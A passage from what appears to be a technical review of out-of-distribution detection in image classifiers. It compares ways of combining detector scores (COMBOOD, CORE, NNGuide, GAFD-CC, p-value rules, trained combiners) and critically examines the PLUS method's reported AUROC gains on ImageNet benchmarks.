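| ImageNet-1K | 1.23 | 0.46 | −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.37 | +0.57 |
| MNIST | 2.57 | 2.17 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.85 | +1.93 |

The implied correlation between the two scores is about 0.52 on both CIFAR sets, so adding the weaker score to KNN helps only if its separation is more than about 0.74 times KNN's. The ratio is 0.78 on CIFAR-10, where the sum helped, and 0.65 on CIFAR-100, where it did harm.

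The ratios in each row had to agree with the gain or loss, because the reported sum determines *r*. The two CIFAR correlations, however, did not have to be so close. Using *r* from CIFAR-10 alone to predict the CIFAR-100 result gives an AUROC of 78.9%, compared with COMBOOD's actual 78.76%.

A better weight would not have helped much on CIFAR-100. With *r* = 0.52, the best weight for the Mahalanobis part is about 0.19, compared with 1 for KNN. The model then predicts an AUROC of 80.4%, only 0.2 or 0.3 points above KNN alone (80.18%).

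A gain of this size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists a standard deviation of 0.15 points for this KNN result. Choosing KNN's number of neighbours by a different procedure lowered the result to 79.91%, a change as large as the predicted gain.

On CIFAR-10, where the second score is stronger, the best weight would be about 0.43. The predicted AUROC at that weight is 91.6%, half a point higher than COMBOOD achieved with equal weights.

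### What the calculation assumes

These estimates rest on three assumptions, of which the use of averages is the least serious. Each near-OOD AUROC is a mean over several datasets, and because the conversion from AUROC to separation is not linear, converting the mean may not give the mean separation. But the implied correlations are still between 0.48 and 0.55 when calculated separately for each of the four CIFAR pairs.

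The assumption of equal spread matters more. COMBOOD does not standardise its two parts, so one may vary more than the other. If the Mahalanobis part varied half as much as the KNN part, the implied correlations would be 0.60 for CIFAR-10 and 0.73 for CIFAR-100. If it varied twice as much, they would be 0.31 and 0.23. Depending on the spread, the best possible AUROC on CIFAR-100 would be anywhere from 80.2%, which is no gain, to about 82%. The calculation therefore illustrates how a sum can do harm, but it does not prove that this happened to COMBOOD.

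The ImageNet-1K results expose a problem with the third assumption, that the scores are normal with the same correlation in both groups. On this dataset, the Mahalanobis part has only 0.37 times KNN's separation. In the model, a positive weight on it can help only if the correlation is below 0.37, however much each part varies. With equal spreads, the reported gain requires a slightly negative correlation. That would be odd for two distances computed from the same network, because both should be larger for an atypical photograph of a known class.

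Another explanation is that the two scores detect different OOD images. Suppose the scores are independent on ID images, and that half of the OOD images raise only the first score and the other half raise only the second, each by 4 standard deviations. Each score alone has an AUROC of 75%, because it is at chance on half of the OOD images. For two independent scores with AUROCs of 75%, the model predicts 83% for the sum. The true figure is 98%, because every OOD image raises the sum by 4. Calculating *r* from these AUROCs would give about −0.8, even though the correlation on ID images is zero.

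The model can therefore greatly underestimate the gain when the two scores fail on different images. Checking whether this happened on ImageNet-1K would require both scores for each image, since AUROCs alone are not enough.

A weighted sum may also be the wrong way to combine scores that are not normally distributed. Liu, Liu and Halabi write in *A min–max combination of biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy* that sums derived by assuming normality can lose much of their efficiency when that assumption is false. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) say in *On the Optimal Combination of Elliptically Distributed Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy* that most biomarkers are not normally distributed. Both papers describe the likelihood ratio as the optimal combination. For OOD detection, this is the probability density of the pair of scores among OOD images divided by its density among ID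 images, so calculating it requires knowing how the scores of OOD images are distributed.

### Choosing a weight without OOD data

The best weight for a sum also depends on the OOD images, which nobody has in advance. One can estimate the correlation *r* from ID images, but not the separations *d*₁ and *d*₂. If the scores vary differently on OOD images than on ID images, the best weight depends on that variation too. In the general form of Su and Liu's result, which *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* restates, the weights depend on the sum of the two groups' covariance matrices.

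When the weight is tuned on an available OOD dataset, the result depends heavily on which dataset is used. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, COMBOOD's Mahalanobis part has an AUROC of 98.78% on SVHN's house numbers, and KNN has 84.15%. By the same calculation as before, the best weight for the Mahalanobis part on SVHN is about seven times that of KNN. On the near-OOD datasets, this weighting would give an AUROC of about 73%, roughly seven points below KNN alone.

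Tuning on MNIST's handwritten digits would lead to nearly the opposite choice. KNN is the better of the two scores on MNIST (82.36% against 60.36%), and the best weight for the Mahalanobis score is about 0.07. That weight happens to suit the near-OOD datasets too, where it would give about 80.3%. But SVHN and MNIST are both far-OOD datasets of digits, and a user couldn't tell from the datasets in advance which one to tune on.

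A score's separation can even change sign from one pair of datasets to another. Javid and colleagues examined how accurately a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructs noisy images. The average error was smaller for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, because SVHN's house numbers are easier to denoise. A detector that treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of OOD data therefore has a negative separation on this pair.

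Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, give a reason to weight the scores differently for near-OOD and far-OOD data. Images of each class typically activate certain feature directions. Far-OOD images mostly fail to activate the directions of the class the network predicts for them, while near-OOD images activate them much as ID images do. A score that detects this failure therefore works well on far-OOD data but barely separates near-OOD data from ID data.

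Shin and Kim's second score instead measures whether the pattern within these directions is unusual for the predicted class. They standardise this score and the existing detector's score on ID images, then add the second score to the first with a weight of 0.5. With Mahalanobis++ on a ViT-B/16 for ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC rose from 79.87% to 81.09%, but the far-OOD AUROC fell from 93.29% to 92.26%. On a ResNet-50, the near-OOD AUROC rose from 74.71% to 78.23% and the far-OOD AUROC from 95.13% to 95.45%. They also found that the near-OOD gain levels off at a weight of about 0.5 on some networks but keeps growing beyond that on others, for which 0.5 may be too small.

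Artificial OOD images are easy to make but can lead to a poor choice of parameters. Mondal and colleagues used images of random noise to choose KNN's number of neighbours for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. The resulting detector had an AUROC of 65.2% on NINCO, compared with 79.9% when they chose the number using withheld classes. On Textures, the difference was only 1.6 points. A fusion weight, like the number of neighbours, is a single parameter that one has to choose without knowing the OOD data.

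Mondal and colleagues withhold some of the known classes at random, train a new network on the rest and treat images of the withheld classes as OOD. These images come from the same collection as the ID images, so they should resemble near-OOD data more than noise does. However, the procedure required training 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10, with between one and five classes withheld, and the tuned detector then runs on a different network trained on all ten classes. Tuning on withheld classes also did not always work better than tuning on noise. With a MobileNet-V2 on ImageNet-1K, KNN reached 65.7% on NINCO with withheld classes and 66.4% with noise.

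Benchmark results can understate this problem. Mondal and colleagues note that OpenOOD tunes its CIFAR detectors on a validation subset of Tiny ImageNet, and Tiny ImageNet is also one of the two near-OOD test datasets. When the detectors were tuned on withheld classes instead, KNN's near-OOD result for CIFAR-10 fell only from 90.64% to 90.50%, while that of PLF, which has seven parameters to tune, fell from 89.74% to 86.75%.

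## Other ways of combining scores

COMBOOD adds its two scores without putting them on a common scale. Other rules rescale the scores before adding them, multiply them, convert them into p-values or train a small model to combine them. These rules differ in the data they need and in how they fail. In the table, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are two OOD scores. The product rule uses *c*₁ and *c*₂, which measure how familiar an image looks, so the minus sign turns their product into an OOD score.

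| Rule | Combined OOD score | Data needed to combine | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised sum | each score minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation, then added | ID images | a weak score counts as much as a strong one |
| Range-scaled sum | each score divided by its range, then added | ID images | one extreme value shrinks a score's influence |
| Product | −*c*₁*c*₂ | none | a factor near or below zero decides the result |
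| Fisher's method | −2(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂) | ID images held out from fitting | correlated scores cause extra false alarms |
| Trained combiner | learned function of *s*₁ and *s*₂ | labelled ID and OOD images | new OOD images differ from the labelled ones |

### Standardised sums: CORE

CORE adds the energy score to a score based on feature directions that do not affect the predicted class's logit. Let *w* be the row of *W* that belongs to the predicted class. Yang and colleagues split the feature into a part parallel to *w* and a part perpendicular to it:

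*z*∥ = (*z*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*  and  *z*⊥ = *z* − *z*∥

The perpendicular parts of training images in the same class tend to point in a similar direction. CORE stores the average direction for each class. For a new image, it computes the cosine of the angle between *z*⊥ and the stored direction of the predicted class.

Suppose *w* is (2, 0, 0) and the stored direction is (0, 0, 1). Two images with features (4, 1, 2) and (4, 2, −1) both get a logit of 8 for this class. The parts of their features perpendicular to *w* are (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, −1). Their cosines with the stored direction are 0.89 and −0.45, so the second image looks much less like a member of the class.

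CORE standardises both scores on training images. It then reverses the sign of the cosine and adds the two scores with equal weight, so that a larger sum means "more likely OOD".

Standardising the scores before adding them raised the AUROC in all five of the paper's settings. The average rose from 82.1% to 84.9% across eight OOD datasets per setting, near and far combined. On the three convolutional networks, the sum without standardising was within 0.3 points of energy alone, so the cosine had little effect. On the two transformers, that sum beat energy by 3.0 and 4.1 points. Energy may vary less between images on those networks, which would give the cosine more influence.

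Yang and colleagues argue that the two scores fail almost independently because *z*∥ and *z*⊥ are perpendicular. But perpendicular vectors can still be statistically dependent, and the energy score also uses the logits of the other classes, which depend on *z*⊥. The measured correlation between the two scores on ID images ranged from 0.06 with Swin-B to 0.49 with a WideResNet-40-2 for CIFAR-100. Even so, adding the scores gave the largest gain over the better one (3.6 points) with the WideResNet, where the two were almost equally good.

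Near-OOD results were mixed. The table gives AUROCs in percent, with NNGuide, a detector that multiplies two scores, for comparison.

| Known classes (backbone) | Near-OOD dataset | Energy | NNGuide | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-18) | CIFAR-10 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-18) | Tiny ImageNet | 80.3 | 80.9 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (WideResNet-40-2) | CIFAR-10 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 76.9 |
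| CIFAR-100 (WideResNet-40-2) | Tiny ImageNet | 77.8 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| ImageNet-1K (ResNet-50) | SSB-hard | 70.3 | 70.9 | 67.6 |
| ImageNet-1K (ResNet-50) | NINCO | 79.5 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| ImageNet-1K (ViT-B/16) | SSB-hard | 71.5 | 65.6 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-1K (ViT-B/16) | NINCO | 77.8 | 77.7 | 83.5 |
| ImageNet-1K (Swin-B) | SSB-hard | 79.1 | 77.3 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet-1K (Swin-B) | NINCO | 84.4 | 88.1 | 90.9 |

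CORE beat energy on only five of the ten pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the cosine works less well when the unknown classes are very close to the known ones, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-O, which they also count as near-OOD, CORE beat energy by 17.9 points on ResNet-50. But ImageNet-O consists of images that a ResNet-50 had confidently misclassified, so energy is at a disadvantage there.

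CORE's lead over COMBOOD depends on how many training images the detectors can use. In the main ImageNet results, they could use about 13 per class. With ViT-B/16, CORE's average AUROC over the eight OOD datasets was then 84.3% and COMBOOD's was 71.2%. With all the training images, CORE had 85.1% and COMBOOD 83.7%. CORE's lead in the main results therefore came mostly from needing fewer training images, which helps only when they are scarce or expensive to store.

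### Products: NNGuide and GAFD-CC

NNGuide, which Park, Jung and Teoh published in 2023, multiplies the classifier's confidence by the image's similarity to stored training features. Write *L* for the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which is the energy score with its sign reversed. If *g* is the similarity to the nearest neighbours, the rule is

NNGuide score = −*L* · *g*

The units of the two factors do not affect the ranking, because doubling every similarity doubles every product. When both factors are positive, ranking by the product is the same as ranking by log *L* + log *g*. This sum weights the two logarithms equally, so the factor with the larger percentage variation has more influence.

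This scale gives very low values a large effect. Suppose an unusual photograph of a known class has a confidence of 16 and a similarity of 0.2, and an image of an unknown class has 10 and 0.5. The products are 3.2 and 5.0, so the known image looks less familiar. If the standard deviations are 3 for confidence and 0.2 for similarity, dividing each score by its standard deviation and adding the results gives 6.3 and 5.8, which correctly ranks the known image as more familiar.

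When scores are multiplied, the ranking also depends on where zero lies. Suppose a known image has a confidence of 12 and a similarity of 0.8, and an unknown one has 11 and 0.5. Their products are 9.6 and 5.5, which is the correct order. Lowering every logit by 14 leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but turns the confidences into −2 and −3. The products become −1.6 and −1.5, so the unknown image now looks slightly more familiar, although each factor still ranks the two images correctly. Adding the scores would preserve the correct order, because the shift lowers both sums by 14.

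Shin and Kim measured NNGuide on seven networks for ImageNet-1K. The table shows average AUROCs (%) on SSB-hard and NINCO. The KNN column is only a rough guide to NNGuide's second factor, because the two methods use neighbours differently.

| Backbone | Energy | KNN | NNGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.21 | 65.04 | 71.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.89 | 68.56 | 77.53 |
| Wide-ResNet50-2 | 78.22 | 72.99 | 80.72 |
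| MaxViT-T | 66.09 | 78.44 | 65.91 |
| ViT-B/16 | 62.41 | 73.93 | 57.29 |
| Swin-T | 73.23 | 71.40 | 60.79 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.82 | 77.91 | 40.71 |

NNGuide beat both energy and KNN on the three ResNets and lost to both on the other four networks. On ConvNeXt-B it was worse than chance, although energy and KNN were both well above chance. A poorly placed zero can produce this pattern, but we cannot tell from the AUROCs alone whether it did so here. The failure also depends on more than the architecture. With a different set of ViT-B/16 weights, Yang and colleagues measured AUROCs of 65.6% and 77.7% for NNGuide on the same two datasets, an average of 71.7%.

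Yang and colleagues blame NNGuide's weaknesses on overlap between its factors, which had a correlation of 0.75 on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 with SVHN as the OOD data. That figure probably overstates the overlap because it seems to pool ID and OOD images, and two good scores correlate in a pooled sample because both separate the groups. In the same comparison, the correlation between CORE's scores was 0.30, but only 0.08 within the ID images.

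GAFD-CC divides a feature-based score by the classifier's confidence, which is also a kind of product. Zou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GAFD-CC*, first subtract the mean feature of the predicted class from the image's feature. They then sort the coordinates of this difference into two groups, according to whether each one raises or lowers the sum of all the logits. Let *a* be the total absolute difference in the raising group and *b* the total in the lowering group, both divided by the sum of the feature's absolute values. With larger scores meaning "more likely OOD", the rule is

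GAFD-CC score = *a* / (*L* + *L*class) + *b* / (*L*all + *L*class)

Here *L*class is the average confidence for training images of the predicted class, and *L*all is the average for all training images. Only the first term depends on the confidence for the new image. If *L*class is 15, a drop in *L* from 15 to 5 raises the first term by 50%. Without *L*class in the denominator, the same drop would triple it, so the class average limits how much very low confidence can affect the score.

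With ImageNet-1K as the known data, GAFD-CC had a near-OOD AUROC of 74.98% on SSB-hard and 85.52% on NINCO. CADRef, the earlier detector it builds on, had 74.70% and 85.25%. GAFD-CC's lead is only about 0.3 points on each dataset, though Zou and colleagues say it "decisively outperforms" its rivals. They do not name the backbone in the near-OOD table.

The new parts also added little in their ablation. On ViT-B/16, over a wider set of OOD data, the distance from the class mean had an AUROC of 86.86%. Splitting the coordinates into two groups gave 86.85%, and adding the confidence terms gave 87.05%.

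### Range-scaled sums

Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, combine nearest neighbours with the energy score to find unknown objects in driving scenes. They score each pixel instead of each image. The neighbour score *N* is the average distance to the three nearest of 100,000 stored features, and *P* is the energy score. They scale both with the extreme values found on the training set:

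combined score = *N* / max *N* + (*P* − min *P*) / (max *P* − min *P*)

They measure success by average precision, which summarises what fraction of the flagged pixels are anomalous across thresholds. Like the AUPR, it depends on how common anomalies are, so its values are not comparable with AUROCs. The test datasets also have no near-OOD group.

| Encoder | Dataset | Energy | Neighbours | Sum |
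|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | RoadAnomaly | 28.58 | 27.81 | 33.55 |
| ResNet-50 | StreetHazards | 23.87 | 15.30 | 25.09 |
| ConvNeXt-T | RoadAnomaly | 40.04 | 40.89 | 46.74 |
| ConvNeXt-T | StreetHazards | 15.79 | 20.30 | 26.55 |
| MiT-B2 | RoadAnomaly | 69.62 | 72.59 | 77.92 |
| MiT-B2 | StreetHazards | 16.11 | 37.33 | 37.44 |
| ViT-S | RoadAnomaly | 56.39 | 79.47 | 79.78 |
| ViT-S | StreetHazards | 18.16 | 45.69 | 43.89 |

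The sum gained about five or six points where the two parts were less than five points apart, and almost nothing where the neighbour score was more than 20 points ahead. It lost 1.8 points with ViT-S on StreetHazards. For ConvNeXt-T on RoadAnomaly, the error rate (FPR95) was 41.7% with the sum and 40.0% with neighbours alone. These results are exceptions to the claim by Galesso and colleagues that the sum beats both parts for every benchmark, architecture and metric.

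A single extreme value can distort range scaling. Suppose 10,000 training distances are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the largest is about 1.4. Adding one faulty image with a distance of 10 makes the maximum seven times as large, which cuts the neighbour score's influence to a seventh. The standard deviation rises by only about a third, so a standardised sum would change much less.

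With clean data, the choice of scaling method makes little difference. When Yang and colleagues scaled the scores in CORE by minimum and maximum, the average AUROC was 84.7%, compared with 84.9% when they standardised them.

### P-values

A p-value expresses a score as a rank among ID images. If *m* of *n* held-out ID images score at least as high as a new image, the new image's p-value is (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1). The ID images must be held out because a detector can give unusually low scores to the images it was fitted on. For example, a stored training feature has a distance of zero to itself.

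Fisher's method combines two p-values into

*T* = −2(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂)

If the two scores are independent on ID images, *T* follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, and a threshold of 9.49 wrongly flags 5% of those images. Dadalto and colleagues combine OOD scores with a rule of this type in *Combine and Conquer*. Magesh and colleagues instead treat the scores as several statistical tests of the same image. The simplest rule for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which for two scores flags an image if either p-value is below 2.5%.

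The two rules suit different images:

| *p*₁ | *p*₂ | Fisher's *T* | Fisher's method | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 11.04 | flags | accepts |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9.42 | accepts | flags |

Fisher's method can detect an image that looks moderately unusual on both scores, as a near-OOD image might. The Bonferroni method works better when an image looks very unusual on one score and normal on the other.

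Yang and colleagues compared similar rules in CORE, using standardised scores instead of p-values. The plain sum was best in all five settings, with an average AUROC of 84.9%. A smooth version of taking the more anomalous score averaged 83.8%, and taking the less anomalous score averaged 82.7%. Yang and colleagues say that the sum flags an image if either score is anomalous, but this better describes taking the more anomalous score. In a sum, a very normal value on one score can cancel an anomalous value on the other.

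Correlation between the scores breaks the false-alarm guarantee of Fisher's method. If the two scores always agree, *T* exceeds 9.49 whenever the shared p-value is below 9.3%, so the detector wrongly flags 9.3% of ID images instead of 5%. Setting the threshold from the combined scores of held-out images restores the 5% rate. This does not change how images are ranked, so the AUROC stays the same, and evidence that the two scores share still counts twice.

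P-values also lose detail for the most unusual images. With 999 held-out images, every test image more unusual than all of them gets the same p-value, 0.001. These ties should matter less for near-OOD data, whose scores mostly fall within the range of ID scores.

### Trained combiners

If labelled OOD images are available, one can fit a model that predicts from the scores whether an image is OOD. Logistic regression, for example, estimates

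log-odds of OOD = *a* + *b*₁*s*₁ + *b*₂*s*₂

This is a weighted sum, and for normally distributed scores with equal covariances it leads to the same weights as Fisher's discriminant. A more flexible model can also learn that an unusually low score is suspicious, which a sum with positive weights cannot do. COOD (Hogeweg et al., 2024) is a trained combiner of this kind and needs labelled OOD examples.

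A trained combiner can learn to ignore a score that would help detect kinds of OOD images missing from its training data. Suppose all the labelled OOD images are textures that raise *s*₁ and leave *s*₂ unchanged. If the scores are independent, the combiner learns a weight of zero for *s*₂. Its AUROC is then 50% on new near-OOD images that raise only *s*₂, by one standard deviation, although *s*₂ alone would reach 76%.

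### How PLUS works

Shin and Kim designed their near-OOD score, PLUS, to be added to any existing detector. They build it with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a vector from a few items in a large dictionary. They divide each training feature by its length, then train the autoencoder to reconstruct it from at most 32 items in a dictionary of 6,144 learned directions.

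The method has five steps:

1. For each class, average how strongly its training images activate each of the 6,144 directions, and keep the 16 with the highest averages.
2. Convert these 16 directions into perpendicular axes, the columns of a matrix *Q*. They span a 16-dimensional subspace that belongs to the class.
3. Project the class's training features onto these axes, and compute the mean *μ* and the covariance *M* of the 16 coordinates.
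4. For a new image, use the subspace of the predicted class and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance within it.
5. Standardise this distance and the existing detector's score on correctly classified ID validation images, then add the distance with a weight of 0.5.

With *u* = *Q*ᵀ(*z* − *b*) for the image's 16 coordinates, where *b* is a fixed offset from the autoencoder, the distance in step 4 is

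*q* = (*u* − *μ*)ᵀ (*M* + 0.001·*I*)⁻¹ (*u* − *μ*)

Defining what is normal for a class requires a fixed set of directions, because the autoencoder activates different ones for different images. With ViT-B/16, two images of the same class shared only about 9% of their combined active directions.

With only 16 dimensions, each class can have its own covariance matrix, which Shin and Kim estimate from at most 300 images. A covariance matrix has 136 distinct entries in 16 dimensions but 295,296 in the 768 dimensions of ViT-B/16, far too many to estimate from 300 images. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem by using one covariance matrix for all classes.

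The constant 0.001 works like the constant *C* in COMBOOD, and it matters because normalised features vary so little. For example, if a class has standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.02 along two of its axes, an offset of 0.05 adds 0.23 to *q* along the first axis and 1.79 along the second. Without the constant, it would add 0.25 and 6.25.

ViM measures the part of a feature that lies outside the main subspace for all classes together, while PLUS measures how unusual the feature's position is inside a 16-dimensional subspace for one class. PLUS doesn't measure anything outside that subspace, so it relies on the detector it is combined with to detect images that are unusual there.

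PLUS adds little computation. Training the autoencoder on stored Swin-T features took seven to nine minutes on one graphics card. Scoring an image takes less than a microsecond once its feature is available, and the statistics for 1,000 classes take up 32 to 126 megabytes.

### What PLUS added to 18 detectors

Shin and Kim added PLUS to 18 detectors on each of seven networks, with ImageNet-1K as the known data. The average AUROC on the near-OOD datasets, SSB-hard and NINCO, rose in all 126 combinations. The table shows six of these combinations. ASH, one of the detectors in the table, sets small feature values to zero before computing the logits.

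| Detector (backbone) | Near-OOD alone | Near-OOD with PLUS | Far-OOD alone | Far-OOD with PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM (ResNet-50) | 72.04 | 77.37 | 92.61 | 94.80 |
| ASH (ResNet-50) | 78.17 | 81.34 | 95.74 | 95.61 |
| Relative Mahalanobis (ViT-B/16) | 79.99 | 81.47 | 92.61 | 92.36 |
| Mahalanobis++ (ViT-B/16) | 79.87 | 81.09 | 93.29 | 92.26 |
| Energy (ViT-B/16) | 62.41 | 73.27 | 78.98 | 85.86 |
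| ASH (Swin-T) | 46.47 | 70.79 | 44.64 | 74.64 |

The detectors that had failed gained the most. ASH was worse than chance on Swin-T, so almost any reasonable second score would have helped it. A stricter measure is to compare the best of the 18 detectors on each network before and after adding PLUS. On this measure, the near-OOD AUROC rose on every network, by 0.9 points (MaxViT-T) to 3.2 points (ResNet-50). The average gains over all detectors were larger, ranging from 3.1 to 7.8 points.

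The 126 improvements are not independent, because all 18 detectors on a network share the same PLUS score and test images, and many of the detectors are closely related. The consistency across the seven networks is stronger evidence than the total count.

The gains were also larger on SSB-hard than on NINCO, the other near-OOD dataset. With Mahalanobis++, PLUS added 2.0 points on SSB-hard and 0.4 on NINCO for ViT-B/16, 6.0 and 1.1 for ResNet-50, and 2.9 and 1.0 for Swin-T. SSB-hard may leave more room for improvement, but many of its images contain known objects, and a detector gets credit for flagging those too. NINCO is the cleaner test, and PLUS improved Mahalanobis++, a strong detector, by about one point or less on it.

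AUROC fell in only one of the 252 combinations of detector, network and near-OOD dataset, by 0.23 points. The near-OOD error rate (FPR95, with OOD as the positive class) was slightly less consistent, rising in four of the 126 combinations. For example, it rose from 65.3% to 67.0% with MSP on Wide-ResNet50-2.

On far-OOD data, the AUROC improved in 321 of 378 combinations of detector, network and dataset, and no loss exceeded about 1.8 points. Losses were most common on Textures, where half of the detectors got worse on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. On these transformers, the PLUS score alone had an AUROC of only 74% to 78% on Textures, compared with about 89% on iNaturalist. Shin and Kim suggest that images of pure texture, which show no objects, deviate little within the predicted class's subspace.

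These losses can cancel the benefit for an already strong detector. For Mahalanobis++ on ViT-B/16, average AUROC over all five datasets fell from 87.92% to 87.79%. A user who expects mostly near-OOD images might still accept the losses.

All of these figures come from Shin and Kim's own experiments, not from an independent replication. The experiments use one set of public weights for each architecture, so they do not measure how much the gain varies between training runs. They also do not include CIFAR, and Shin and Kim leave smaller datasets to future work.

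### Which parts of PLUS matter

PLUS combines a choice of subspace with a covariance for each class. Shin and Kim varied the two separately, with Mahalanobis++ as the existing detector. The table gives near-OOD AUROCs in percent. Its values for the full method differ slightly from the main results because they come from a separate run.

| Second score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
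| None | 79.87 | 74.71 | 78.92 |
| PLUS | 81.23 | 78.22 | 80.90 |
| PLUS subspace, one covariance shared by all classes | 80.61 | 74.79 | 80.35 |
| PLUS subspace, plain Euclidean distance | 80.33 | 75.46 | 80.04 |
| Random subspace, covariance per class | 79.57 | 74.47 | 78.49 |
| 16 random autoencoder directions, covariance per class | 79.34 | 74.83 | 78.00 |
| All feature dimensions, covariance per class | 80.52 | 75.58 | 79.11 |
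| Principal components of each class, covariance per class | 81.64 | 76.69 | 81.42 |

A random subspace did not help on any of these networks, so the gain does not come merely from adding another Mahalanobis distance. How much the covariance matters depends on the network. With a shared covariance, the PLUS subspace kept more than half of the gain on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T but almost none of it on ResNet-50.

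The sparse autoencoder itself is harder to justify. Principal components, the directions in which a class's features vary most, are simpler and standard, and they gave a higher near-OOD AUROC than the autoencoder on five of the seven networks. Their averages over all seven were practically equal, at 79.70% and 79.73% respectively.

Shin and Kim prefer the autoencoder because it is more consistent. It fell at most 0.93 points short of the best subspace on any network, compared with 1.91 for principal components. That makes it a reasonable choice for use across many networks, but someone who uses only a transformer might do better with principal components.

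The number of directions per class matters mainly when a few directions contain most of the features' variation. Reducing the number from 16 to 2 hurt near-OOD detection most on the two networks where this concentration was strongest. On ResNet-50, it also made far-OOD detection worse for 11 of the 18 detectors. The size of the dictionary had less effect. When PLUS was combined with another detector, using OOD test data to choose the size separately for each network, instead of using 6,144, would have added only 0.23 points of near-OOD AUROC on average.

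The fusion weight is a compromise between near-OOD and far-OOD performance. With Mahalanobis++, far-OOD performance typically peaked at a weight near 0.25 and then declined. Weights below 0.5 kept most of the near-OOD gain. Shin and Kim say they fixed the weight at 0.5 in advance, without tuning it, to favour the established detector. A weight of 0.25 might have been the better compromise on some networks, but choosing it for that reason would have required OOD data.

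### PLUS or any second detector?

Combining two detectors often helps, whichever two are used, so PLUS needs to be compared with ordinary pairs. Shin and Kim replaced the PLUS score with the score from one of six existing detectors: Mahalanobis++, the relative version of Mahalanobis++, ViM, KNN, GEN (a logit-based score) and ASH. They standardised these scores in the same way and again used a weight of 0.5. The table shows the average increase in near-OOD AUROC, in points.

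| Backbone | Gain from PLUS | Gain from an existing detector | PLUS better than Mahalanobis++ as the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 6.48 | 3.88 | 15 of 17 detectors |
| ResNet-50 | 4.83 | 1.86 | 17 of 17 |
| Swin-T | 6.55 | 4.14 | 14 of 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 3.79 | 1.66 | 16 of 17 |
| Wide-ResNet50-2 | 3.12 | 2.92 | 11 of 17 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7.75 | 4.90 | 16 of 17 |
| MaxViT-T | 5.84 | 4.22 | 9 of 17 |

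Existing detectors can therefore provide a large part of the average gain, and almost all of it on Wide-ResNet50-2. The averages also favour PLUS because the six alternatives include ASH, which was near or below chance on ViT-B/16, Swin-T and MaxViT-T. In the fairer comparison, with Mahalanobis++ alone, PLUS was the better second score in 98 of 119 cases, but in only nine of 17 on MaxViT-T.

Shin and Kim then added PLUS to pairs of existing detectors. Pairing each of the six detectors with each of the 17 others gave 102 pairs per network and 714 in total. Adding PLUS raised near-OOD AUROC for every pair, with average gains of 1.7 to 5.1 points depending on the network. Shin and Kim conclude that combining existing detectors does not supply the information in PLUS.

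The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because it has no control that adds a third existing detector. Going from two scores to three may help in general, just as going from one to two does. Adding a third score also lowers the first score's relative weight, since the added scores now have a combined weight of 1 instead of 0.5. If the first detector is poor, this alone can improve the result. A fair test would add Mahalanobis++ or KNN to the same pairs with the same weight and compare the gains.

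The random-subspace result is better evidence against a generic ensemble effect. Replacing the class-specific directions with random ones, while keeping the number of scores, the fusion weight and the form of the distance the same, removes the whole gain. Together with the wins over Mahalanobis++, this suggests that the class-specific directions contain information about near-OOD images that Mahalanobis++ misses. How much they would add to a well-chosen combination of three existing detectors is untested.

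## Near-OOD results on shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark runs many detectors on the same networks and images, so its results do not depend on which baselines and test sets a detector's developers chose. If it also tests one of a combined detector's scores separately, readers can see what the other score adds. OpenOOD v1.5 allows this comparison for ViM because it also tests the energy score, one of ViM's two components.

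### ViM and the energy score

ViM ranks images by the energy score plus a residual term, so any difference between ViM and energy on the same network comes from the residual. Zhang and colleagues measured both, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-18 for the other three sets of known classes. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

| Known classes | MSP, near | Energy, near | ViM, near | Energy, far | ViM, far |
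|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 87.58 | 88.68 | 91.21 | 93.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 80.91 | 74.98 | 79.77 | 81.70 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 82.50 | 78.68 | 90.86 | 91.26 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 | 75.89 | 72.08 | 89.47 | 92.68 |

ViM's residual improved far-OOD detection on all four sets but near-OOD detection only on CIFAR-10. On the other three, it lowered near-OOD AUROC by 3.8 to 5.9 points, which put ViM below plain softmax confidence (MSP). On ImageNet-1K, 13 of the 18 other post-hoc detectors in the benchmark had a higher near-OOD AUROC than ViM, but only two had a higher far-OOD AUROC.

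Chance differences between training runs cannot explain the losses on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset, and the standard deviation of each near-OOD result was at most 0.24 points. The 1.1-point gain on CIFAR-10 is less certain, because the standard deviations there were 0.46 points for energy and 0.28 for ViM. ImageNet-1K has no standard deviations because the benchmark uses a single set of public weights.

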